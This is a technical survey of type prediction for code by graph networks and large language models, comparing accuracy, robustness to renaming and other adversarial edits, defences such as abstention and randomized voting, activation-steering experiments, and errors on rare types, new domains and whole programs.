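After ordinary training, GNT had kept a correct answer at 47.4% of positions, so the new version's adversarial accuracy is much worse. Its advantage is that its answers are almost never wrong, before or after an edit, while a user of the ordinary network cannot tell which answers would survive an edit. The few errors were mostly present before any edit. If 0.07% of the answers were wrong in the original programs, those errors cover 0.02% of all positions, which is the whole gap between 99.98% and 100%. When an edit did affect one of GNT's answers, the network nearly always abstained.

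The draft includes results for a graph transformer with only some of the components.

| Components | Positions answered | Of these, correct under every edit | Share of all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 2.5% | 14.4% | 0.4% |
| Abstention and adversarial training | 2.0% | 28.9% | 0.6% |
| Abstention, adversarial training, refinement and chain | 24.1% | 95.9% | 23.1% |

Robustness with abstention was above 99.7% in all three cases, so that measure alone does not distinguish a nearly useless model from one that answers at a quarter of positions. The last row of the table adds refinement and the chain together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

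It would help to know which positions make up that quarter. In the colour example, the network predicts types for literals and standard library calls and abstains for both parameters. If the same holds across the test set, a type checker could have inferred many of the robustly predicted types without a neural network.

Without abstention, GGNN reached 87.7% accuracy on unedited code, a point higher than after ordinary training, and 67.0% adversarial accuracy. Adversarial training alone had brought adversarial accuracy to 57.9%, so the other components added about nine points. The break rate fell from 39.9% after ordinary training to 23.6%, which means the random search still broke nearly one in four correct predictions. A stronger search might have broken more.

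The abstract of the paper's first version reported a higher robustness of 84%, with an accuracy of 88%. Those figures are for a graph transformer under that version's smaller attack budget, and the 67.0% is for GGNN under the full budget, so the two results don't measure the same thing.

In the draft, training and testing also used the same kinds of edits. The draft mentions two test positions that the strictest chain got wrong because the code had a structure absent from both the training programs and the edits. Robustness to renamed variables and wrapped expressions may not extend to kinds of edits that the network has never seen.

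### Proving that no renaming does harm

None of these scores is a guarantee, but after refinement one can sometimes check every renaming. This works because a network has a fixed vocabulary and treats all names outside that vocabulary alike. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and one name that can still affect the prediction, the check takes about 10,000 runs. With two such names it takes about 100 million, so the method is practical only for very small graphs.

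Interval bound propagation can avoid trying the names one by one by computing lower and upper bounds on every number inside the network across all allowed renamings. If the lower bound on the correct type's score is above the upper bound on every other type's score, no allowed renaming can change the answer. The bounds tend to loosen from layer to layer, though, and can become too loose to prove anything. Bielik and Vechev suggest adapting the technique to their models but leave open how to make it precise enough for realistic networks.

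Han, Song and colleagues (2026) use a statistical method that needs no training or access to a model's internals (*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*). They make 100 copies of each piece of input code, and in each copy they pick 90% of the identifiers at random and insert, replace or delete some of their characters. They then take a majority vote over the model's answers for all the copies. Names that mislead the model tend to do so only in their exact spelling, so misspelling them often removes the effect.

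Han and colleagues tested this defence on CodeBERT, which they used to detect defects in code. Three attacks had an average success rate of 42.4% without the defence and 9.7% with it, while accuracy stayed at about 62%. Two older defences that require further training left the success rate at 21.8% and 27.3%. The main drawback of the new defence is that it is slow, because every answer takes 100 runs of the model. It took 0.72 seconds per input, compared with less than 0.02 seconds for the older defences.

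The vote can also provide a guarantee. Suppose that a program has seven names and that each copy hides all but one of them, chosen at random. An attacker who changes three names can affect only the copies that show one of those three, or 43% of the total. If the model was right on nearly every copy before the attack, the correct answer keeps its majority. In general, if a program has $h$ names and each copy shows $k$ of them, changing $r$ names affects a share

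$$\beta = 1 - \binom{h-r}{k}\bigg/\binom{h}{k}$$

of the possible copies. Han and colleagues report that for defect detection the guarantee covers changes to 1.63 identifiers per program on average, out of 6.55.

But the proof assumes that a hidden name leaves no trace, so that the original and attacked programs produce identical copies whenever all the changed names are hidden. The procedure that Han and colleagues ran only misspells the names. If an attacker changes `hex` to `color`, a copy may contain `colr`, which the original program would be very unlikely to produce. The guarantee therefore holds when names are masked completely, but it does not strictly cover their procedure.

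They did not test type prediction. A vote of this kind could well protect the prediction for `hex.substring(1)`, which is a string whatever the parameter is called, but it could do little for the parameter of `greet`.

### Replacing names with placeholders

Replacing every freely chosen name with a placeholder makes a model completely immune to renaming. Let $c(x)$ be the program $x$ with its names replaced by `var0`, `var1` and so on, in order of first appearance. The colour function becomes

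```
(var0, var1) => {
  var2 = parseInt(var0.substring(1), var1);
  var3 = var2 >> 16;
  ...
}
```

whether its parameter was called `hex`, `color` or `banana`. If $x'$ differs from $x$ only in such names, then $c(x') = c(x)$, so the model receives the same input and must give the same answer. No search or adversarial training is necessary.

Replacing names with numbered placeholders does not make a model immune to edits other than renaming. If someone inserts an unused variable at the top of the function, every later placeholder gets a new number, and the model's answer may change. The tool also has to know which names it can safely replace, and this is hard to determine for object fields that code may also read through a string.

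A larger drawback is that placeholders discard evidence. For example, nothing in `greet(var0)` suggests a string. LambdaNet's accuracy fell sharply when Wei and colleagues removed its contextual links, and o3's fell sharply when He and colleagues gave it Haskell functions without meaningful names. A model trained on placeholder code might lose less accuracy than o3 did, but it could not recover information that only the names contained.

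LambdaNet splits names into words and learns a separate vector for each word that occurs more than once in the training data. It randomly assigns each rarer word to one of about 50 shared placeholder vectors, with new assignments on each run. The network can usually distinguish two rare words this way, but it cannot learn to associate a particular rare word with a type. Swapping one rare word for another should therefore have little systematic effect, although replacing a common word with a rare one still removes information.

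A tool could also combine two models. The first would receive placeholders instead of names and could abstain. If it did, the tool would query a second model that uses names. A misleading name could then affect the prediction only where the rest of the code did not determine the type.

### Graphs that are sparse by design

Bielik and Vechev's method learns which links to remove, but a designer can also leave links out from the start. LambdaNet's graph has no syntax nodes and links unknown types only where a logical fact or a hint relates them. Bielik and Vechev expected this design to make LambdaNet robust but did not test it, and Wei and colleagues, who developed LambdaNet, measured its accuracy only on unedited code.

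LambdaNet's design rules out some harmful edits. It replaces every literal with a marker for its type before building the graph, so `16` and `7` both become "number", and changing one number to another leaves the graph unchanged. An unused expression such as `7 - 2;` adds nodes with few or no links to the rest of the program, so it should have little effect on other predictions.

Renaming, however, can change the links that depend on shared words. In the `restore(network)` example, renaming the parameter to `n` removes its name link to `MyNetwork`. A programmer could also create a misleading link by giving an unrelated variable a name that contains "network". Dropping these links would make the model more robust to renaming, but it would also remove the evidence they provide.

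### Pretraining on edited copies

Researchers can also prepare a network for edits through contrastive pretraining. Before training on a particular task, the network learns to give similar vectors to edited copies of the same program and dissimilar vectors to different programs. *Contrastive Code Representation Learning* (2020) applied this to type prediction for TypeScript. Its best model predicted 54.0% of types correctly, compared with 45.1% for the compiler's built-in inference. Both figures are for unedited code, so they do not measure whether the predictions were more robust to edits.

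A more recent version is by He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*. They continued the pretraining of CodeBERT and three similar models on code that they had edited in six ways, such as renaming all variables at random, turning `for` loops into `while` loops and swapping the branches of an `if` statement. For a program with vector $z_i$, the contrastive part of the loss is

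$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{j \ne i}\exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\tau)},$$

where $P(i)$ contains all the other copies of the same program in the batch and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates similar vectors from dissimilar ones. The loss is low when the program's vector is closer to those of its own copies than to those of other programs. A common older version of this loss counts only one copy as a match, so if a batch happens to contain several copies of a program, training pushes some of them apart.

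The pretraining raised the models' scores on edited test programs by a median of 8.1 points for finding programs that do the same thing and 3.6 points for sorting programs by the problem they solve. These gains recovered less than half of the points lost to the edits. The test programs combined the same six kinds of edit used in pretraining, and the researchers claim robustness only to those.

This kind of pretraining may not carry over well to type prediction. It trains a single vector for a whole program, while a type predictor needs a separate one for each position. And if it makes the vectors independent of variable names, it removes the evidence a model needs to predict the types of parameters like the one in `greet`.

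A search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no new defence tested on type prediction, apart from experiments that steer a language model's internal activations. Shen and colleagues tried to make language models rely less on names in other code-comprehension tasks by changing the prompt and training the models further. Names still influenced the models' answers, but they had chosen representative remedies to see how persistent the problem was, rather than to build the strongest possible defence.

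## Whether large language models are still misled

Renaming can still make large language models mispredict types they had predicted correctly, but the size of the effect differs between experiments. Renaming one Python variable barely changed the accuracy of three models when nearby code determined the variable's type. Replacing every name in a set of Haskell functions cut the best model's accuracy from 90% to 56%. A third experiment collected thousands of failures, but its design does not allow an estimate of how common they are.

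### Editing until a prediction fails

In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) collected cases where language models mispredict types. They wanted to know whether the models rely on how a program uses its variables or only on textual patterns, such as variables named `n` usually being integers. The first version, from 2024, covers the code models StarCoderBase 1B and 7B. The published version adds Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, CodeLlama Instruct 7B and Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B.

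StarCoderBase can fill gaps in code. Models of this kind typically learn to do so from training files that developers have cut into three pieces, with the middle piece moved to the end. The model then has to write the missing part from the code on both sides of it. For type prediction, the gap is where an annotation belongs:

```
def is_palindrome(s: ___):
    s = s.lower()
    return s[::-1] == s
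```

The right answer here is `str`, Python's name for a string. The code after the gap supports it, because `lower` is a string method.

Lucchetti and Guha started from annotations that a model predicted correctly, in Python and TypeScript files that pass a type checker. They applied edits at random, one after another, and queried the model after each. When it gave a wrong type, they stopped and saved the edited program as a failure. They used four kinds of edit:

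- renaming a function's parameter
- renaming a class or another type that the program defines
- giving a built-in type a second name and using that instead
- deleting a type annotation other than the one in question

They maintain that the edited programs still contain everything needed to predict the type, but this is not always true, even in their own examples. In one, a function adds its parameter `x`, which the programmer annotated as `float`, to a field of a `Point` object. Nothing in the code rules out an integer, so a model can infer `float` only from convention, and renaming `x` to `tmp` weakens that cue.

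Another example comes from a real Python file of 70 lines. Shortened, it looks like this:

```
class KafkaAvroBackend(RepositoryBackend):
    def __init__(self, config: ___, ...):
        producer_config = get_producer_config(config)
```

The developer had annotated `config` as `dict`, Python's type for a table of keys and values, and the model predicted this correctly. After Lucchetti and Guha renamed `config` to `__tmp0`, the model predicted `Repository`, which they class as a hallucination. The model may have derived it from the name of the parent class, `RepositoryBackend`. Programs often keep their settings in a `dict`, so the renaming removed real evidence about the type, as it does with `name` in `greet`. Even without that evidence, an ideal predictor would be very unlikely to answer `Repository`.

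The method produced several thousand failures for each model. Because it kept only failures, the dataset cannot show what share of correct predictions would have stayed correct after the same edits. Some very simple programs never led to a wrong answer.

Most of the models had also been trained on the original files. A model may have memorized some of the annotations, so an edit could break a prediction just by making the code less similar to the training text.

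### Correcting the failures from inside the model

Lucchetti and Guha then tried to repair the failed predictions without retraining the models or changing the programs. They used activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. At each layer, a language model produces a vector for every token, called an activation. Let $A_\ell(p)$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ for the last token before the missing type in program $p$. For a set $D$ of pairs, each with an original program $p^+$ that the model got right and an edited version $p^-$ that it got wrong, the steering vector is the average difference:

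$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p^+,\,p^-)\in D}\big(A_\ell(p^+)-A_\ell(p^-)\big).$$

The steering vector was computed from hundreds of pairs of programs and added to the model's activations on other programs it had failed on. This worked best in the later middle layers, and steering five adjacent layers worked better than steering one or three.

Accuracy without steering is zero on these programs by construction. A random vector serves as the comparison, because any disturbance might occasionally tip a wrong answer into a right one. The 2024 version of the paper gives these results for StarCoderBase 1B, as the share of failures corrected:

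| Edits that caused the failure | Python, steering | Python, random vector | TypeScript, steering | TypeScript, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | 90% | 10% | 75% | 11% |
| Deleted annotations | 48% | 20% | 41% | 31% |
| Renamed variables | 24% | 17% | 29% | 26% |
| All kinds mixed | 36% | 16% | 51% | 11% |

The pattern was similar for the 7B model, where steering corrected 84% of the Python failures from renamed types and 20% of those from renamed variables. In the published version, steering corrected 50% to 60% of the TypeScript failures from mixed edits, depending on the model, and up to 80% of those from renamed types.

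Vectors computed from one language also worked on the other. With StarCoderBase 1B, a TypeScript vector corrected 85% of the Python failures from renamed types, compared with 90% for a Python vector. A Python vector corrected 77% of the TypeScript failures, compared with 75% for a TypeScript vector. Transfer was weaker for mixed edits, where vectors from the other language corrected 27% of Python failures and 34% of TypeScript failures, compared with 36% and 51% for vectors from the same language.

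Steering almost always helped more than putting two solved examples of edited programs in the prompt. Fine-tuning matched steering in the one case that the 2024 version reports, where StarCoderBase 1B reached the steered model's accuracy on Python after a single pass through training data with renamed types.

### Whether the models have a sound mechanism

Lucchetti and Guha give two possible explanations for the failures. A model may never have learned a way to predict types without the familiar text, or it may have learned one but not use it when the program looks strange. They conclude that the second is correct, because steering could restore the right answers.

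The experiment adds the same steering vector to every prompt, so the vector cannot contain the right answer for each program. In the published tests, no type is the correct answer for more than four of the 100 programs in a set, so a vector that simply pushed the model towards one type could correct at most four failures. When steering corrects dozens, the particular types have to come from the model's own processing of the edited programs.

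Renaming only the types in a program leaves variable names such as `config` in place, and a steered model may still depend on them. The high recovery rate for renamed types therefore does not show that the model infers types from what the code does.

Renamed variables are the harder test. On these, steering StarCoderBase 1B did only seven percentage points better than a random vector in Python and three points better in TypeScript. The published test sets have 100 programs each, and at that size, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The evidence is better for the 7B model, where steering corrected 26% of the TypeScript failures and a random vector corrected 9%, though steering still left about three in four failures uncorrected.

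Low recovery does not refute the claim either, because no mechanism could restore a prediction where the name was the only good evidence for the type. The published version also reports that steering worked less well for models and edits where more of the answers counted as wrong passed a type checker (a correlation of −0.69). Many of those answers were only imprecise, such as `any`, or `dict` where the developer had written the more specific `Config`. Lucchetti and Guha infer that they found a mechanism for predicting types but not one that controls how precise the types are.

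The failure of the prompt examples is harder to fit into Lucchetti and Guha's account. If the model only failed to recognise the task in an odd-looking program, two solved examples should have made the task clear. They take the result to mean that prompting is a poor way to reach the mechanism. The examples could equally have failed because the model recognised the task but had no reliable way to do it.

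Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, looked for type information in the activations directly. They generated 90,000 small programs in each of three forms: Java, Python with annotations and Python without. Names and constants were random, so a name gave no clue to a type. Each program has a call with part of the function's name missing, as in this Python example:

```
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1
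def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)
n = 25
y = f_?(n)
```

Only `f_a` accepts a number, so the call must be to `f_a`. Gorgone and Carcassi ran the programs through two older code models, SantaCoder and CodeLlama 7B, and trained linear probes on the activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that can only take a weighted sum of a vector's entries. If it can predict the type of `n`, the activation contains that type in an easily readable form.

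The reported probe scores subtract the accuracy of a control probe trained on random labels, which was close to chance. With the control's accuracy added back, the probes identified which of eight types the argument had about 97% of the time for both models in Python without annotations. When Gorgone and Carcassi gave the variables names that suggest a wrong type, accuracy fell to about 88% for SantaCoder and 74% for CodeLlama, so the type was harder to read from the activations but still usually recoverable.

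Both languages share some of this information, which is consistent with the transfer of steering vectors. A probe trained on Python without annotations and tested on Java was right about 85% of the time for SantaCoder and 60% for CodeLlama.

A different probe was used to predict which of the two functions fits. It was nearly always right in Java, where the programs declare their types. In Python without annotations, its accuracy was about 62% for CodeLlama and 54% for SantaCoder, compared with 50% for guessing. The type of `n` is easy to infer because the constant `25` is right next to it. Picking the function also requires inferring from `x + 1` and `len(xs)` what each function accepts, and the probe's results give little evidence that either model had done so.

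This is some evidence against the view that these models have a sound mechanism that the right prompt would activate. It is not conclusive, because a linear probe can miss information that a model stores nonlinearly. A probe can also find information that the model never uses, and Gorgone and Carcassi do not claim that the types they found affect what the models write.

### Renaming when nearby code settles the type

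The steering experiment mixes types that follow from the code with types that a model can only guess from names. Shen and colleagues avoided the second group by choosing 317 Python variables whose types follow from nearby assignments. They deleted annotations, comments and descriptions that revealed the type, then asked each model to pick each variable's type from 15 options.

Each variable appears under its original name, a placeholder and a misleading name, while all other names in the file stay the same. The last column below gives the highest break rate consistent with the three accuracies.

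| Model | Own name | Placeholder | Misleading name | Highest possible break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.5% | 88.3% | 89.0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6% | 79.5% | 84.9% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 90.2% | 87.4% | 25% |

Replacing the original names did not change scores by a statistically significant amount. The only significant difference was between the two edited versions for GPT-4o-mini, which unexpectedly scored 5.4 points higher with misleading names than with placeholders. Most of the errors and changes involved variables that hold a `dict`, as in the `config` example. Scores for many simple types, such as strings and numbers, were perfect or nearly perfect.

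For all three models, most correct predictions must have stayed correct after both renamings, since even the highest possible break rates are below 50%. The actual break rates are probably well below these limits, because a variable whose type is hard to infer under one name tends to be hard under another.

The same researchers found much larger effects on other tasks. Here are their results for GPT-4o-mini:

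| Task | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of a variable | 82.6% | 79.5% | 84.9% |
| Judging whether a description fits the code | 88.3% | 79.7% | 67.9% |
| Choosing between two descriptions | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |
| Completing a function | 88.2% | 83.9% | 73.2% |

The models were misled most clearly when they had to choose which of two descriptions matched the code. The wrong description belonged to an unrelated function, which also supplied the misleading names. Replacing the original names with placeholders did not hurt performance, so the code contained enough information without them. With the misleading names, however, GPT-4o-mini chose the wrong description nearly a quarter of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so almost half the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

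The tests differ in how much of the code they change as well as in the task, so the results don't by themselves show that type prediction is more robust. Shen and colleagues renamed only one variable in the type test, but renamed every name that the code defines for itself in the other tasks. Descriptions also tend to share words with the names in a function, which makes names more useful in tasks that involve descriptions than in type prediction. They say that the type test is not meant for direct comparison with the rest.

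Predicting a program's output is a better comparison, because the code alone determines the output and there is no description to match. *When Names Disappear* reports that removing meaningful names lowered the share of outputs predicted correctly on the first attempt from 85.7% to 76.1% on one set of Python programs. On a set of competition problems, the share fell from 85.4% to 71.2%, although names in such programs are mostly one or two letters long. So removing names may cause a model to get an answer wrong even when the code fully determines it. But tracing a program's output takes many steps, while most of the types in the test by Shen and colleagues follow from one or two assignments.

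### Replacing every name in a Haskell function

He and colleagues tested longer chains of reasoning with types. Their 188 Haskell functions are in a statically typed language, where the compiler works out every type before the program runs. The model has to give a function's signature, meaning the types of its inputs and output, and the prompt contains the signatures of all the functions it calls. A simplified example would be:

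```
not  :: Bool -> Bool
even :: Int -> Bool
odd n = not (even n)
```

The second line states that `even` takes an integer and returns a boolean. The model has to give the signature of `odd`, which is `Int -> Bool`. With all names replaced, the same task becomes:

```
f1 :: T1 -> T1
f2 :: T2 -> T1
f3 f4 = f1 (f2 f4)
```

The answer is now `T2 -> T1`, which still follows from the lines above. `f2` accepts a `T2`, so the input `f4` must be a `T2`, and `f1` returns a `T1`. A compiler could infer the type equally easily in both versions.

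All the language models were much less accurate on the second version. The robustness score in the last column is the accuracy on the second version divided by the accuracy on the first.

| Model | Original names | All names replaced | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.0% | 27.1% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.1% | 25.9% | 0.32 |
| o1-preview | 86.2% | 53.7% | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.4% | 55.9% | 0.62 |
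| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89.7% | 53.0% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 52.0% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.3% | 47.5% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.6% | 41.1% | 0.50 |

He and colleagues ran into a known performance problem with the Claude 4 models during their tests, so the figures for Claude 4 Sonnet may be too low. The scores of GPT-5 and its two smaller versions differ by at most a point on the original functions, but by up to 11 points once the names are removed.

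The fall has several causes, and not all of them are fragility. To separate the effects of different names, He and colleagues replaced one kind at a time for GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Replacing the names of types, such as `Int`, reduced performance the most, followed by replacing the names of functions and variables. Replacing type variables had much less effect. A type variable is a letter such as `a` that stands for any type, and changing it to `t1` removes no meaning. This makes it a useful control, since a model that did worse with any unfamiliar symbol should have done worse here too. The control is weak, though, because about a quarter of the functions have no type variables.

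The most damaging edit is thus to replace type names such as `Int` and `Bool` with names such as `T1` and `T2`, which Shen and colleagues did not try and few programmers would ever do. A model can use a good deal of what it learned in training about `Int` and `Bool`, but it has to infer everything about `T1` and `T2` from the signatures in the prompt.

Memorization probably also explains part of the drop in score. The functions are decades old and among the most widely copied Haskell code, so a model may well have memorized their signatures. It could then give the correct type for the original function from memory, but not once the function is called `f3`. If so, the score before the names were replaced overstates how well the model infers types, rather than the score afterward understating it.

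Accuracy also drops partly because the rewritten functions are harder, as shown by the larger gains from reasoning on them. Three models could answer either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning raised accuracy by 5 points on the original functions (from 78.2% to 83.5%) and by 21 points on the rewritten ones (from 30.3% to 51.1%), closing about a third of the gap between the two versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 3 points on the original functions and 9 on the rewritten ones, and a large Qwen3 model gained 6 and 9.

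So these models could find at least some of the lost answers by taking more steps. "Misled" is also the wrong word, because a name like `f3` does not suggest any type. The results show how much these models depend on familiar names when the code itself contains the whole answer, but He and colleagues' experiments do not show how much of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 35-point loss came from memory, difficulty or a real dependence on names.

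More training on code did not reliably reduce the dependence. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code scored higher than the general version on the original functions (82.5% versus 74.5%) but lower on the rewritten ones (31.9% versus 36.2%). Extra training on mathematics raised the largest Qwen2 model's score from 63.8% to 71.3% on the original functions and from 21.8% to 33.5% on the rewritten ones. He and colleagues could compare both kinds of training in only two model families, so this pattern may not hold generally. Similarly, Bielik and Vechev found that training on ten times as many programs made their graph transformer more accurate but no more robust.

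### Why the three results differ

Differences between the models explain little of the disagreement, because both tests that report accuracy included GPT-4o-mini. Its initial accuracy was nearly the same on each, 82.6% on the Python variables and 82.1% on the Haskell functions. Renaming one variable in the Python code changed its accuracy by about three points at most, while replacing every name in the Haskell functions lowered it by 56 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo similarly lost about two points in Python and 45 in Haskell.

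| | Lucchetti and Guha | Shen and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | parameters, types and annotations | one variable's name | every name |
| Edited versions tried | as many as it takes to cause a failure | two | one |
| Does the code settle the type? | not always | yes, close by | yes, in several steps |
| Accuracy after editing | zero by design | within about 3 points of the original | 56% for the best model |

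The amount of code changed is probably the largest factor. When Shen and colleagues gave one variable a misleading name, the other names in the file remained correct and could compensate for it, whereas the rewritten Haskell functions have no informative names left.

The Haskell and Python tests also differ in the length of their answers. A Haskell signature counts as correct only if all of its parts are right, so small losses on each part compound. If a signature has three parts and the model gets each right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole signature right 86% of the time. If its accuracy on each part falls to 80%, its accuracy on the whole signature falls to 51%. Losses don't compound this way in the Python test, where each variable has a single type from a list of 15.

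Differences in search effort explain how the Python test can show almost no effect while Lucchetti and Guha find thousands of failures. A test that tries only two new names will usually miss a rare weakness that a longer search would find. The targets also differ, because Lucchetti and Guha kept positions such as the `config` parameter, where renaming removes real evidence, while Shen and colleagues excluded them.

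Renaming one variable is therefore unlikely to change the predicted type when the surrounding lines make that type clear, even with models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The risk is greater for parameters and for types that take several steps to infer. It also grows when someone obfuscates a whole file, as many websites do with their JavaScript before publishing it.

None of the three experiments measures adversarial accuracy as it was measured for the 2020 networks, which is the share of positions where a model stays correct under every edit. Those networks scored only 45% to 52%. Shen and colleagues tried two edits per position, compared with 1,300 for Bielik and Vechev. Adversarial accuracy also can't be computed from a collection of failures.

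### Testing current models

The newest model in these experiments is GPT-5, released in August 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so its results are a poor guide to how current models, as of December 2026, would do. In the Haskell test, however, GPT-5 was no more robust than o1-preview, which OpenAI released about a year earlier, despite the general progress between the two. Both had a robustness score of 0.62.

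A worst-case search on a current model would be affordable. Testing the 317 variables that Shen and colleagues selected, with the 1,300 tries per position that Bielik and Vechev used, would take about 412,000 short queries. The types of these variables follow from nearby code, so a wrong answer after a valid renaming would be a real failure rather than a result of missing evidence.

Such a test would need a control that tests of the older networks did not. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, because it usually picks its words partly at random. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a wrong type on each run, it would have a 73% chance of failing at least once in 1,300 runs, even if nobody edited the program. A tester would therefore have to run the model on the unedited program just as many times and attribute only the additional failures to the edits.

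## Errors that accuracy hides without an adversary

A type predictor can fail in ways that its accuracy does not show, even when nobody edits the code to mislead it. Because accuracy is an average over positions, a model can score well while it gets most uncommon types wrong, does worse on unfamiliar kinds of software, or makes at least one mistake in nearly every project. These errors differ from adversarial ones, in which an edit to the code turns a correct prediction wrong.

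### Rare types

In the Python corpus that Allamanis and colleagues collected for Typilus, the ten most frequent types account for about half of all annotations. They scored common types separately from rare ones, which they defined as types occurring fewer than 100 times. Their 2020 results show how much the average score depends on the common types.

| Model | All types | Common types | Rare types |
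|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network with a fixed list of types | 46.1% | 74.5% | 5.9% |
| Graph network with similarity learning | 50.5% | 69.7% | 23.1% |
| Typilus, which combines the two | 54.6% | 77.2% | 22.5% |

If a share $w$ of the test positions has a common type, then

$$\text{accuracy} = w\,A_{\text{common}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{rare}}.$$

Typilus's three figures imply that $w$ is about 0.59. Common types therefore contribute about 45 of its 54.6 percentage points of accuracy, so a model that matched Typilus on common types but got every rare type wrong would still score about 45%.

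The mix of types in the test set can also determine which model has the higher overall accuracy. The network with a fixed list beats similarity learning by 4.8 points on common types but loses by 17.2 points on rare ones, so it would score higher overall on a test set where common types made up more than 78% of positions.

Some errors on rare types are minor. Many rare types are unusual combinations of ordinary parts, such as a dictionary of lists of strings. When Allamanis and colleagues ignored everything inside a type's brackets, so that `List[int]` counted as correct for `List[str]`, Typilus's score on rare types rose from 22.5% to 41.2%.

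Averages also hide differences between kinds of position, such as function returns and parameters. *PastaLean* (2026) describes a rule-based tool that translates Python into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In single-file tests, the tool inferred 90.1% of function return types but only 45.1% of parameter types. Parameters were the hardest category for every tool on the leaderboard.

### Code from another domain

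Programmers may also use a type predictor on software unlike its training data. Gruner, Sonnekalb and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Evaluation of a Deep Learning-Based Type Inference System*, tested how well Type4Py performs on such software. They collected 4,783 repositories that use NumPy, a library for numerical computing, and 3,129 that use Flask, a framework for websites. They also used an existing dataset that mixes many kinds of software. They trained Type4Py on one dataset, tested it on another, and compared the result with that of a model trained on the same kind of code as the test set.

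Their main score is F1, which accounts for both wrong predictions of a type and missed instances of it. They averaged it over all types, weighted by how often each occurs, so common types dominate it too.

Gruner and colleagues (2022) published figures only for tests on scientific code and said that the reverse directions gave similar results. *TIPICAL* (Elkobi, Gruner and colleagues, 2023) later reported Type4Py's scores in both directions. The first two rows below come from the 2022 paper and the last two from *TIPICAL*.

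| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | F1 when trained on the test domain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed | scientific | 45.2% | 59.3% | 14.1 points |
| web | scientific | 49.1% | 55.3% | 6.2 points |
| scientific | web | 47.4% | 49.3% | 1.9 points |
| scientific | mixed | 44.0% | 44.7% | 0.7 points |

The two models trained and tested on scientific code have different scores because Gruner and colleagues removed duplicates separately for each pair of datasets.

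The reverse directions differ more than they first appear to. Both large differences occur on scientific code, and the amount of training data may explain part of them. The scientific training set had about 477,000 annotations, compared with 398,000 in the mixed set and 251,000 in the web set. In the first two rows, the model trained on the test domain therefore had both more data and more relevant data. In the last two, the model trained on other code had more data, which may have made up for its unfamiliarity with the test domain.

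Scientific projects also seem to have more in common with each other. In one comparison, the scientific test set shared 6,226 types with the scientific training set but only 2,249 with the mixed one. The 14-point drop is real, but it is probably a poor guide to the effect of changing domains in general.

Type4Py can predict only types that occur among its labelled examples. When Gruner and colleagues trained it on the mixed dataset, those examples lacked about 88% of the distinct types in the scientific test set. Most of the missing types were rare, so they covered only about 27% of the positions, but the model could not predict any of those positions correctly. Excluding these positions raised its F1 from 45.2% to 62.3%.

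The model trained on scientific code also improved, from 59.3% to 73.0%, when Gruner and colleagues removed the types new to it. The gap between the two models therefore shrank only from 14.1 to 10.7 points. By this measure, unseen types explain about a quarter of the gap, though the comparison is rough because each model had a different set of unseen types and so was tested on different positions.

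The change of domain lowered F1 most on rare types. On common types, the model trained on mixed code scored 73.2%, compared with 82.6% for the one trained on scientific code. On rare types, the scores were 8.3% and 31.4%.

Unfamiliar names mattered much less. Between 5.6% and 7.6% of the words in the new domain had no learned vector, so the network received no information from them. When Gruner and colleagues learned the word vectors from all the data, this share fell below 1%, but F1 rose by less than one point. This does not show that Type4Py is robust to renaming, since the score is an average over ordinary code.

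Gruner and colleagues put all of a project's files in the same split. F1 was seven points higher when they split by file instead, but someone annotating a new project would not get that gain.

Further training on labelled code from the new domain brought Type4Py to about the level of a model trained on that domain from the start. Two methods that need no labels from the new domain did not help.

Elkobi and colleagues instead built TIPICAL, a system that can abstain. It computes the average vector for each known type and finds the two averages nearest to a new position. If both averages are almost equally near, it abstains. Over eight tests, its average F1 was 79.5%, compared with 49.0% for Type4Py. It also abstained at 93% of the positions whose type was absent from training.

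TIPICAL predicted a type at only about 34% of positions, and its score leaves out the rest. It gave the right type at about 27% of all positions, far fewer than Type4Py. A fairer comparison would have scored Type4Py on only the third of positions where it was most confident.

### Whole programs

These scores treat each position separately, but the annotations in a program also have to fit together. In *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?*, Yee and Guha checked whether predicted types do so in 513 popular JavaScript packages, including 142 with no existing type declarations. They tested DeepTyper, LambdaNet and InCoder, a language model that can fill gaps in code, by inserting each model's most likely types into the packages and running the TypeScript compiler.

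| Model | Packages without errors | Files without errors | Uninformative types in those files | Match with handwritten types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTyper | 20.7% | 43.4% | about 60% | 32.1% |
| LambdaNet | 8.9% | 25.2% | about 25% | 41.5% |
| InCoder | 19.1% | 69.2% | about 40% | 27.3% |

The paper's abstract reports that 21% of packages and 69% of files pass with the best model. The best model was DeepTyper for packages and InCoder for files. InCoder's file score would be about 65% without one package that has more than 400 files, all of which passed.

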